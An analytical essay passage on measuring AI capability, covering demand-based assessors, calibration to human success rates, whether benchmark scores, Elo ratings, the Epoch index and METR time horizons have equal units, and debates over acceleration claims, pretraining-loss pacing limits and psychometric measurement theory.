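An average score is little help in predicting whether a system will answer a particular question correctly. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent on the AIME mathematics questions, but using that figure as a prediction would give the easiest question the same chance of a correct answer as the hardest. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained *assessors*, programs that use a question's demand ratings to predict whether a given system will get it right.

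They compared these assessors with two alternatives that worked from the question's text. One used numerical representations of the text, and the other was a language model with additional training on the prediction task. The assessors based on demands were more accurate, especially on tasks and benchmarks absent from their training. Predicting results on questions from an unfamiliar source is a harder test than the one Ho and colleagues used, and the assessors' accuracy on it suggests that the ratings capture features that matter across many kinds of task.

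Good predictions don't prove that each rubric measures the ability it is named after. Zhou and colleagues expect an important part of the predictability to come from how unusual a question is, how much material it contains and how easy it is to guess. An assessor could make good use of these features even if its ratings for logical reasoning were poor. To test the reasoning rubric, an evaluator would need to see how much accuracy the assessor loses without it, and whether it helps most on questions that require reasoning.

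### Relating the levels to human performance

Level 3 in logical reasoning isn't necessarily as difficult as level 3 in knowledge. Romero and colleagues try to make levels comparable across abilities by basing each level on how rare success is in a population. Without calibration, success might become ten times rarer with each level on one scale and three times rarer on another. At level 3, one person in 1,000 would then succeed on the first scale, but one in 27 would succeed on the second.

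They took questions with known human success rates from five public sources, including the international school assessments PISA and TIMSS. A language model rated the questions with the rubrics. To estimate the success rate on each question in the target population, they gave a language model the question, the success rate of the people who took the test, and descriptions of both groups. They instructed it to consider factors such as access to education, age and how much people forget after leaving school.

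To check these estimates, Romero and colleagues had the language model predict a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as one age group. The best version made small errors and mostly kept the questions in the right order. But this only tests extrapolation within groups that took the exam. Extrapolating from school pupils to all adults in the world is a much larger step, and nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of humanity. The highest levels are especially uncertain because, if each level is ten times rarer than the last, level 5 represents one person in 100,000, and most samples would contain no such person.

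On the calibrated scales, current AI systems had higher levels for knowledge than for other abilities, relative to people. An uncalibrated profile couldn't support that comparison, because the same level might mean different things for different abilities.

Calibration also makes difficulty depend on a population again, this time of people instead of AI models. Romero and colleagues prefer a human population because the population of AI models changes so quickly. They cite evidence that the same questions tend to be hard for people and language models, at least on simple tasks such as addition and anagrams. Where that isn't true, a calibrated level would still describe how rare success is among people, but it would poorly predict whether an AI system will succeed.

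### How independent are the demand ratings?

The rubrics largely answer the circularity objection. A rater assigns a level from the question's content, so the level stays the same if every system improves or if a broken grader marks every answer wrong. A failure at a low level is therefore informative, because it conflicts with the rating instead of raising the estimated difficulty.

It is less certain that the rated demands cause the failures. Agreement between people and a language model is evidence that they interpret the rubric in the same way, and so that the ratings are reliable, but they could agree perfectly on a feature that has no effect on AI systems. The 18 demands are also moderately correlated across questions. If questions that need more reasoning also tend to need more specialised knowledge, a system that lacks only the knowledge could appear weak at reasoning.

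To separate the effects of reasoning and knowledge, an evaluator could write pairs of questions that require the same knowledge but differ by one level in reasoning, then test whether the system's success rate falls by the amount its curve predicts. Such pairs would be hard to write outside arithmetic, because an extra step of reasoning about law or medicine usually requires knowing another fact.

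## Whether capability scores have equal units

Many claims about AI progress compare the sizes of gains. Someone who says progress has sped up assumes that a ten-point gain this year represents as much capability as a ten-point gain last year, which requires at least an interval scale. If the scores are only ordinal, rescaling them in a way that preserves their order can turn an acceleration into a slowdown.

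Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no published measure of AI capability has an interval scale. Getting from a score to a claim about capability takes two inferences. The first is from the score to the quantity the test measures, such as a tendency to answer mathematics questions correctly, and the second is from that quantity to what people mean by being good at mathematics. Rankings can remain correct through both inferences even if the relationships are loose, but a claim about how much better one system is than another needs relationships that are nearly exact. For example, faster runners tend to be better footballers, but someone who runs 10 per cent faster isn't a 10 per cent better footballer, even though running speed has a true zero and equal units.

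### Percentages of right answers

Each percentage point on a test represents the same number of questions, but not necessarily the same amount of capability. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, random guessing sets a floor of 25 per cent, and errors in about 6.5 per cent of the questions set a ceiling near 93 per cent. The newsletter Understanding AI reports MMLU scores of 43.9 per cent for GPT-3 in 2020, 86.4 for GPT-4, and 90.2 for GPT-4.1 in 2025.

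GPT-4's raw score was 42.5 points higher than GPT-3's, and GPT-4.1's was 3.8 points higher than GPT-4's, so the first step was 11 times as large as the second. If an evaluator instead expresses each score as a share of the range from 25 to 93 per cent and takes the log odds, the first step is only 3.5 times as large. The three models rank in the same order on both scales.

The mix of tasks also matters in the middle of the range, as Lizka Vaintrob pointed out before Lewis in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*. If a benchmark includes many tasks of similar difficulty, small improvements around that difficulty produce large jumps in score. FrontierMath has about 300 problems, so a 20-point gain means solving about 60 more. A model might do that by getting better at mathematics in general, or by learning one technique that 60 similar problems require.

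Vaintrob doubts that combining many benchmarks will average out such distortions. Designers tend to build tests that separate the models available at the time, so 20 benchmarks that show the same trend may amount to only about three independent pieces of evidence.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

AI researchers had already argued about a curve whose shape depended on their choice of metric. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models performed at about chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. They called these abilities emergent because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models.

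Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that abilities often seemed to emerge suddenly because of the scoring rule. For example, a model might have to produce a five-digit answer, with the same independent chance of getting each digit right.

| Chance of getting each digit right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
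| Average number of wrong digits | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a completely correct answer | 3% | 8% | 17% | 33% | 59% |

As GPT-3 models get larger, the number of wrong digits in their arithmetic answers falls steadily, but the share of correct answers barely moves at first and then rises sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a measure that gave partial credit turned this sharp rise into a smooth one. On the benchmark collection BIG-Bench, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit. The researchers also produced apparent emergence in image-recognition networks by choosing a sufficiently strict metric.

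Wei answered that people often care about exactly what the strict metric measures. An accountant, for example, has little use for a sum with only four of its five digits correct. This is a good defence of the metric as a measure of usefulness, but it implies that the sharp rise is in usefulness and may not occur in the underlying skill.

In another reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues plotted performance against how well each model predicted text, instead of against its size. On several tasks, models stayed at chance level until their prediction error fell below a certain value, even under metrics that gave partial credit. The scoring rule therefore doesn't explain every case. But their result also depends on the scale chosen for the horizontal axis.

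An ordinal scale is enough to show that some models perform at chance level and others above it. Calling the change sudden requires equal units, because it compares the sizes of different gains.

### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

Elo ratings, familiar from chess, avoid one of these problems because their units have a definite meaning. AI leaderboards use ratings of this kind when people compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer. The ratings derive from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength s:

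P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

If competitors A and B have strengths s_A and s_B, the odds that A beats B are s_A to s_B. If A is twice as strong as B, and B is twice as strong as C, A should beat B in two games out of three and C in four out of five. An evaluator can check the second prediction against actual results. Doubling a competitor's strength doubles its odds against every opponent, and a competitor of strength zero would always lose, so the strengths have a ratio scale.

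An Elo rating R is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, plus a constant. This gives

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

On the Elo scale, a lead of 120 points means odds of about two to one anywhere on the scale. Elo ratings therefore have equal intervals, although their zero is arbitrary. The Rasch model from item response theory uses the same equation with a question in place of the second player, so its intervals are equal in the same sense.

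These units measure winning, however, which depends on the format of the contest as well as the competitors. Suppose A beats B in 60 per cent of single games, a lead of 70 points. In best-of-three matches, A would win 64.8 per cent of the time, and the lead would grow to 106 points without either player improving. For a player who wins 90 per cent of single games, the lead would grow from 382 points to 616. The first lead grows by a factor of 1.5 and the second by 1.6, so the ratio between them also changes slightly.

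In chess, winning and being good at the game can usually be treated as the same thing, but most uses of AI have no opponent. Lewis points out that a model could outscore a rival on 99.9 per cent of programming tests, odds of about 1,000 to 1, without being a thousand times better at programming.

Forecasts can depend on the choice between strengths and ratings. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested methods that first predict an intermediate measure, such as an Elo rating, and then use it to predict benchmark performance. A forecaster who fits a straight line to past Elo ratings assumes that Bradley–Terry strength grows exponentially. Fitting a straight line to the strengths would give a different forecast from the same games.

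### How the link function sets the Epoch index's intervals

Epoch AI's page *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes the index's scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about may not change linearly with the index, and that a single value means nothing without others to compare it with.

Lewis objects that these intervals come from the link function, the S-curve in the index's formula. The table uses three models that score 50, 73 and 88 per cent on one benchmark, and compares the steps between them under three possible curves.

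| Link function | Step from 50% to 73% | Step from 73% to 88% | Second step divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, as in the Epoch index | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Straight line | 23 points | 15 points | 0.65 |
| Cauchy, which levels off more slowly | 0.88 | 1.64 | 1.9 |

Depending on the curve, the last model's advance over the second is equal to, smaller than or much larger than the second's advance over the first. Using many benchmarks narrows the choice of curve, because two models should be the same distance apart on each benchmark. But this check works only if every benchmark has the same curve, apart from shifting and stretching. Lewis finds that assumption doubtful in principle and only roughly true in practice. Without it, the data would determine only the order of the models.

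Lewis regards the choice of curve as a fairly minor problem for the overall picture, since the index has a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order, so a graph of ranks looks much like a graph of index values. This high correlation is less reassuring for claims about acceleration, because a line whose slope doubles halfway along still has a correlation of almost 0.99 with a straight line. A rescaling could therefore keep a correlation of 0.97 and still create or remove a doubling in speed.

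Ranks also depend on companies' release schedules. If a developer splits one large improvement into 100 small releases, each setting a new record, the best model's rank rises by 100 places instead of one. The Epoch index doesn't count releases this way, but the models in the data influence which benchmarks people build, and those benchmarks shape the index.

### Time horizons in human working time

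METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, expresses capability in human working time. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task that it is predicted to complete with a stated probability, usually 50 per cent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. It relies on estimates for the rest.

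Each model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a curve:

P = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, a model with h = 8 hours and β = 1 has an 80 per cent horizon of 2 hours.

Working time has a true zero and a familiar unit, so a two-hour task takes twice as long as a one-hour task. Vaintrob includes time horizons among the measures with reasonably natural units. Time horizons may also be less sensitive than raw scores to the mix of tasks. If METR added 50 more one-hour tasks, the share of tasks solved could change a lot, but the fitted horizon might hardly change.

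Human time has equal units, but a task that takes a person twice as long might not require twice the capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. The second horizon is about 2.5 times as long, but Opus 4.6 might not be 2.5 times as capable.

- *Read linearly*, the step between them was 426 minutes. That is larger than the 293 minutes from zero to Opus 4.5, so one release added more capability than the whole earlier history of AI.
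- *Read logarithmically*, the step was log₂(719/293), or about 1.3 doublings. METR's estimates for GPT-2 are around 0.5 to 3 seconds, which puts Opus 4.5 some 12 to 15 doublings above it. The new release then added roughly a tenth as much as all the progress since GPT-2.

Lewis considers the linear reading absurd. The example uses an unusually large jump, and the exact figures are uncertain. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours 11 minutes when it excluded public tasks. If Opus 4.5's figure stayed about the same, as most models' did, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be only about 0.6 doublings. But the objection doesn't depend on this pair of models. On an exponential trend, every doubling adds as much as everything before it, so recent progress will always look much larger than earlier progress on a linear reading.

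Lewis suggests that the exponential growth in AI time horizons comes from how long tasks take people. As a task gets harder relative to a person's ability, the time they need grows exponentially, so a given gain in ability cuts that time by a constant proportion rather than a fixed number of minutes. Psychologists have long modelled response times this way. If this holds for METR's tasks, steady gains in an AI system's ability would produce exponential growth in its time horizon, and the logarithm of the time horizon would be the better measure of capability.

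This explanation also implies that a task's length depends on who does it. METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its paid testers on tasks taken from maintaining METR's own code. If the tasks were timed using people who took half as long on every task, all the horizons would halve, but the number of doublings between two models would stay the same. If those people saved a larger share of the time on long tasks than on short ones, the number of doublings would fall too.

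### METR's defence of the trend

METR doesn't claim that a model with twice the time horizon is twice as capable, although news reports often do. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), for instance, describes AI as becoming twice as good about every seven months by METR's measure. In a January note on limitations, METR (2026) warned that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. An AI agent that needs half as many interventions may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

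The note's writer, one of the main researchers behind the measure, still defends the long-run trend of one doubling every six to seven months. The tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, or 13 doublings, so a twofold error at one end would change the estimated slope by only about 8 per cent. This argument supports the trend over many years well, but it is much weaker for claims about a single year, in which the horizon might double only two or three times. The note also reports a warning from Tom Cunningham, another METR researcher, that most of the longer tasks have no recorded human times, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

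Evidence from other fields supports comparing doublings instead of minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but were growing at similar rates. If one horizon were always 50 times shorter than another, both would double the same number of times over any period. Self-driving was an exception, improving by only about 0.6 doublings a year.

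The March note adds some evidence from the shape of the fitted curves. METR normally fits a separate slope β for each model, so the ratio between two models' horizons can differ between 50 and 80 per cent success. When METR gave every model the same slope, the curves predicted results on unseen families of tasks slightly better. With a common slope, one model's horizon is the same multiple of another's at every success rate. Differences in log horizon then work like differences in Elo rating, since each doubling of the horizon multiplies the odds of success on every task by the same factor. Several other curves predicted about as well, so this result supports equal units but doesn't settle the question.

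The highest horizons are the least reliable. The March note counted about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and estimated that an individual's time on a task can easily be three times too high or too low. The longest recorded times are probably exaggerated, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if chance errors inflated its time. METR's rough correction for this would lower the leading models' horizons by about 30 per cent, but any reduction from zero to 60 per cent was plausible. METR now labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

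### Did progress accelerate in 2024?

Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to grow 90 per cent faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon grew 40 per cent faster from October 2024. The timing roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully with four measures: its index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, a mathematics index and the coding benchmark WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight kinds of trend to the early data and compared how well each one predicted later results. They repeated this with four ways of selecting models, partly so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. Acceleration appeared in the first three measures but not in WeirdML. A pair of straight lines best described those three, with reasoning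 models improving two to three times as fast as the others.

None of these checks changes the tests, and Lewis thinks the tests could explain the result. METR's shortest tasks are single steps in software work, while most of the longer ones require many steps. If the steps are independent and a model's reliability on each rises from 90 to 95 per cent, its score rises by 5 points on single-step tasks but from 35 to 60 per cent on ten-step tasks. Steady improvement would seem to speed up when the leading models moved from the short tasks to the long ones. The same arithmetic is involved in the dispute over emergent abilities.

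Lewis finds signs of this in METR's data. The leading models' scores began to rise faster once they reached about 25 per cent, close to where the tasks change from single-step to longer ones. The March note also describes a strange result that is consistent with this. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Without failures on the short tasks, the fitted curve could be steeper, so it crossed 50 per cent earlier.

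The Epoch index's mix of benchmarks changed over time, which could also affect the index. Suppose models improve by 10 points a year in both knowledge and reasoning until reasoning models arrive, and then by 5 points a year in knowledge and 15 in reasoning.

| Weight on reasoning | Annual gain before | Annual gain after |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | 7.5 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 75% | 10 | 12.5 |

Measured progress slows, keeps the same pace or speeds up depending on how the benchmarks are weighted. From 2024, designers released many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning, and Lewis calculates that these distinguish between models about 1.5 times as sharply as the earlier ones. The index gives more influence to benchmarks that distinguish more sharply. In the mathematics index, the only benchmark from before 2024 also distinguishes between models least sharply.

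WeirdML fits this explanation, since it is one benchmark with a fairly shallow slope. It also fits Epoch AI's own explanation, that developers hadn't trained their models for WeirdML's unusual rules of five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to rule out an acceleration with confidence. Lewis admits that the case for a measurement artefact is far from conclusive. Evaluators would need to run old and new models on tasks of the same kind, spread evenly over a wide range of difficulty, to settle the question.

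The acceleration may well be real for mathematics and programming, which developers targeted. It appears in both the index and the time horizon, but their agreement is weaker evidence if both switched to reasoning-heavy tasks at about the same time. They also disagree on its size, which is 90 per cent on the index and 40 per cent on the time horizon. If index points and doublings of the horizon were equally good units of the same thing, the two figures should be about the same.

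### Is Anthropic improving its models twice as fast?

The same question arose over a much more consequential figure in November 2026, when METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). After 11 weeks at the company, METR staff concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

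Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

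"Twice as fast" compares two slopes, so it requires a scale with equal intervals but not a true zero. Suppose each point above the level Anthropic had reached in October 2025 represents only a fraction c of the capability that an earlier point did. The true ratio of the slopes is then 1.9 × c, so there is no speed-up if c is about 0.53. With the all-developer estimate of 1.4, there is none if c is about 0.71. A confidence interval for the slopes doesn't cover this kind of error, because it is calculated as if all points on the index were equal.

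Nobody has shown that later points are worth only half as much as earlier ones, and METR had other evidence, including interviews and internal data that Anthropic didn't allow it to publish. We can therefore be more confident in the direction of the finding than in the number. News coverage tended to repeat the number without the qualification about well-specified tasks. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

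Safety policies can depend on such a number. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from private figures that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. No current capability index has units good enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a policy that depends on such a ratio needs a wide margin.

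The cause of the speed-up is also in dispute. METR attributed most of it to AI's help with research. In a comment on the assessment, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that the pace of improvement in OpenAI's models had doubled once in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that the pace for Anthropic's models had doubled once in late 2025. Anthropic might just have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later. Both explanations rely on the same index, so showing that its intervals are equal wouldn't settle which one is right.

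### Pretraining loss as a measure of progress

Later in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using a different measure, *pretraining loss*, to limit the pace of AI development. Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting text, measured before developers train it further for particular kinds of task. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. Perplexity, the form Pachocki prefers, is the exponential of the loss.

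Loss has a definite unit and a true zero, at which a model would predict everything with certainty. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. METR's estimate of 1.9 is for a different company, so the two figures don't contradict each other. But treating seven as the speed-up in AI capability would require assuming that each 0.01 reduction in loss adds the same amount of capability.

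There is good reason to doubt that equal drops in a language model's loss represent equal gains in capability. Text is never fully predictable, so the loss can't fall to zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. If the minimum were 0.6, a fall from 0.9 to 0.8 would remove a third of the avoidable error, and a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove half of what remained.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's response to the proposal, includes the company's own loss curve and describes the drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The main drawback is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. The table shows some of the figures, as reported by the Japanese news site oaoage in *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

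| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but a worse index score, so the two measures rank these models differently. Stretching or compressing either scale wouldn't change its ranking, which shows that loss and the index measure different things.

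Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. This limit depends only on the order of losses, so it doesn't require equal intervals. It also requires a given loss to mean the same thing for every developer, but developers measure loss on their own private code. Kaplan accepts comparisons of the loss curves' slopes but not of their values. Even comparing slopes assumes that a fall of 0.01 on one company's code is equivalent to a fall of 0.01 on another's.

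A limit also needs a measure that still ranks models correctly when companies have a reason to cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a very capable model could work without the letter Z. It would have a higher loss because it would predict ordinary text badly wherever that letter occurred, but it would be almost as useful.

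### Claims that need only order

The table sorts common claims about AI progress by the weakest scale that can support them.

| Claim | Scale needed |
|---|---|
| This model is more capable than that one. | Ordinal |
| Developer B reached Developer A's level six months later. | Ordinal |
| B went from one given level to another in half the time A took. | Ordinal |
| The latest release was a bigger advance than the one before. | Order of differences |
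| Progress is twice as fast as last year. | Interval |
| Capability doubles every seven months. | Ratio |

The third claim is about speed, but it doesn't need an interval scale. Suppose A's best model passes 140 on an index in January, B's passes 140 in July, and both reach 150 the following January. B covered the same range in six months instead of twelve. Any rescaling that preserves order doesn't change those dates, so B was twice as fast over that range even if nobody knows how much capability it represents. One developer's progress this year covers a different range from its progress last year, so METR couldn't compare Anthropic with its own past in this way.

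The fourth claim requires less than full interval measurement. Lewis thinks people can often put differences in a rough order without being able to measure them. For example, most would agree that the United States is closer to Iceland than to North Korea in how democratic it is. Similar judgements about AI models could show that one release was a larger improvement than another, but not that it was twice as large.

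Evaluators can also measure some effects of AI directly, in existing units. To find out whether AI speeds up research, they could randomly assign comparable projects to teams with and without it and record the hours each team takes. If the teams with AI took 20 hours instead of 40, that would be a true factor of two, measured without using a capability score. The result would apply only to those teams, projects and tools. METR's January note explains that a time horizon can't replace this experiment because the speed-up also depends on how long people spend writing instructions, waiting for the model and checking its work.

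## Disputes over whether fairness and capability can be measured at all

Some critics doubt that capability is a quantity, and if it isn't, a better index can't correct unequal units. Others think that fairness means too many different things to measure, or that measuring fairness or capability changes it. If these critics are right, larger benchmarks and cleaner data won't solve the problem.

### Is ability a quantity?

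Lengths can be added, so two one-metre poles laid end to end are as long as a two-metre pole. Nobody has shown that abilities add up in a comparable way, and Michell (2008), in *Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?*, argues that they may not. The claim that a mental attribute is a quantity is an empirical hypothesis that could be false. Michell calls psychometrics, the science of mental testing, pathological because its researchers neither test this hypothesis nor notice that they depend on it.

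Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, argues that a scientist who wants to measure an attribute has to both show that it is quantitative and construct a procedure for estimating its amounts. Someone who fits a capability index to benchmark scores has constructed a procedure but has not shown that capability is quantitative.

Comparing ratios sometimes requires knowing quantities, not just their order. We know from order alone that 12/3 is greater than 10/5, because 12 is larger than 10 and 3 is smaller than 5. But order isn't enough to compare 12/6 with 10/4, because both numbers in the first ratio are larger. In the Rasch model, the chance of success depends on the ratio of ability to difficulty, measured on a suitable scale. A strong system will do better on an easy question than a weak system does on a hard one whether ability is a quantity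 or only an order, so the informative comparison is between a stronger system on a harder question and a weaker system on an easier one.

Michell blames the neglect of this issue on psychologists' wish to be accepted as scientists and on their competition for research money after the Second World War. That may explain why few people tested the hypothesis, but it isn't evidence that the hypothesis is false.

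### What a good fit proves

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, replied to an earlier version of this argument. They agreed that the argument applies to classical test theory, the theory behind averaging right answers. It defines a person's true score as their average score over endless independent repetitions of the test. Every test has such an average, so no data could contradict the theory. Item response models, however, can fail to fit the data, and researchers often reject them when they do. The Rasch model is also a form of conjoint measurement that allows for random error.

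When a measurement model fits the data poorly, researchers can't tell from the poor fit alone which assumption is wrong. They assume that the attribute is a quantity, that it alone explains the answers, and that success follows a particular curve, and they test all of these assumptions together. Borsboom and Mellenbergh consider this normal, citing the Duhem–Quine thesis, a philosophical view that scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation.

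Michell answers that a good fit isn't very persuasive when test designers have thrown out the questions that fitted badly, since with enough effort they could find questions to fit any model. The Rasch model also depends on error to set the distances on its scale. It infers them from success rates, such as 73 per cent for a system one unit above a question's difficulty and 88 per cent for a system two units above. If testers removed nine-tenths of the random influences, both systems would succeed more than 99.99 per cent of the time. With no error, the answers would show only whether each system was above or below each question's difficulty, so more precise testing would turn an interval scale into an ordinal one. Michell compares this to an astronomer who sees planets around a star through a haze and finds that they vanish when the haze clears.

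This is a good reason to look for other evidence of quantity, and Michell concludes only that. It doesn't show that ability is merely ordinal. Mass is a quantity, even though a perfect balance that compares two objects gives only their order. But the problem does matter in practice for language models, because developers can run a model so that it gives almost the same answer every time. The percentages then come mostly from differences between questions that the index treats as equally hard, so the size of a unit depends on how varied the benchmark's questions are.

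Conjoint measurement offers a more direct test. An evaluator doesn't need exact ties, because a condition called double cancellation uses inequalities. These success rates are invented.

| | Hard task | Middle task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| System 2 | 45% | 55% | 70% |
| System 3 | 55% | 75% | 85% |

System 2 does better on the hard task than System 1 does on the middle one (45 per cent against 40), and System 3 does better on the middle task than System 2 does on the easy one (75 against 70). If a score rises with the sum of the system's ability and the task's easiness, System 3 must also do better on the hard task than System 1 does on the easy one. It does worse (55 against 60), so no additive scale fits the table, even though the systems rank in the same order on every task and the tasks rank in the same order for every system.

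With 100 independent attempts at each combination, the standard error of that last gap would be about 7 points, so a 5-point violation could easily be luck. In *Evaluating the Equal-Interval Hypothesis with Test Score Scales*, Domingue (2014) notes that measurement error makes the conditions hard to verify, and evaluates a Bayesian method for checking them. AI researchers could reduce the error to about 2 points with 1,000 attempts, which would be impractical with people. Psychologists have seldom tried either approach. In *Additive conjoint measurement and the resistance toward falsifiability in psychology*, Heene (2013) found that four decades of work on conjoint measurement had changed mainstream research very little.

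A clear violation would show that no additive scale fits those systems and tasks, but ability might still be a quantity. Borsboom and Mellenbergh imagine a question that some highly intelligent people get wrong because they look for a more complicated answer than the official one. Such a question could violate additivity and still provide information about intelligence. If the table passes, equal intervals become more credible, but only for the systems and tasks in it. The result also depends on the statistical model. According to *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples*, the Rasch model can arguably count as conjoint measurement when it fits, unlike more flexible models. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a more flexible formula, with a separate slope for each benchmark.

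Michell regards even these tests as second best, and wants a theory that explains why one question takes exactly twice as much ability as another. Neither psychologists nor AI researchers have such a theory. They can more easily escape Michell's charge of pathology, because he exempts anyone who openly acknowledges that treating an attribute as a quantity is a provisional assumption, as Perrier does in a programme for AI.

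The objection is weaker against fairness metrics, which compare proportions calculated from counts, but it is stronger when people interpret a difference between those proportions as an amount of unfairness.

### Abilities made of unlike skills

Michell later developed a stronger argument that abilities can't be quantities because the steps between their levels differ in kind. Larroulet Philippi examines this argument in *Is Quantitative Measurement in the Human Sciences Doomed?* The main example is a scale of elderly people's independence, based on 12 capacities such as climbing stairs, bathing and dressing. Losing the ability to climb stairs is a different kind of loss from losing the ability to bathe, so neither is larger than the other. Similarly, the skills needed to progress from easy to moderate mathematics questions may differ in kind from those needed to progress from moderate to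 very hard ones.

The same seems true of a language model that progresses from school problems to research problems. But Larroulet Philippi shows that the argument undermines Michell's conclusion that these attributes are ordinal. If independence is just a collection of capacities, two people who have lost different capacities can't be ranked or called equal, and neither can AI systems that succeed on different tasks.

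Larroulet Philippi's main reply is that researchers can propose a single underlying property that helps cause success on all the tasks associated with an ability, instead of defining the ability as a list of those tasks. Mass, for instance, affects both how heavy an object feels and how hard it is to push. This reply is coherent but demands a lot of work, because researchers have to specify how the proposed property affects each result and then test their account. Larroulet Philippi cites well-informed critics who say that most psychometricians don't do this.

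### Does the construct have to exist?

Is such an underlying property real, or just a useful way to summarise behaviour? Theories of validity disagree about how much this matters.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) sets the strictest standard for validity. On its *causal account*, a test is valid only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Cronbach and Meehl's *nomological account* defines a construct by its place in a *nomological network*, a set of stated relations among constructs and observable things. The *inferential account*, which Messick developed and Michael Kane refined, asks whether the evidence justifies a particular interpretation and use of the score.

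| Account | Evidence that a system reasons well | Evidence about fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Something inside the system constitutes reasoning ability, and changing it changes the scores. | A specific cause, such as an applicant's recorded race, changes the decision. |
| Nomological | Reasoning scores relate to other scores as a theory predicts. | The metric relates to harms and other metrics as a stated theory of fairness predicts. |
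| Inferential | The scores justify a stated use, such as checking contracts. | The metric suits the decision, and acting on it has acceptable consequences. |

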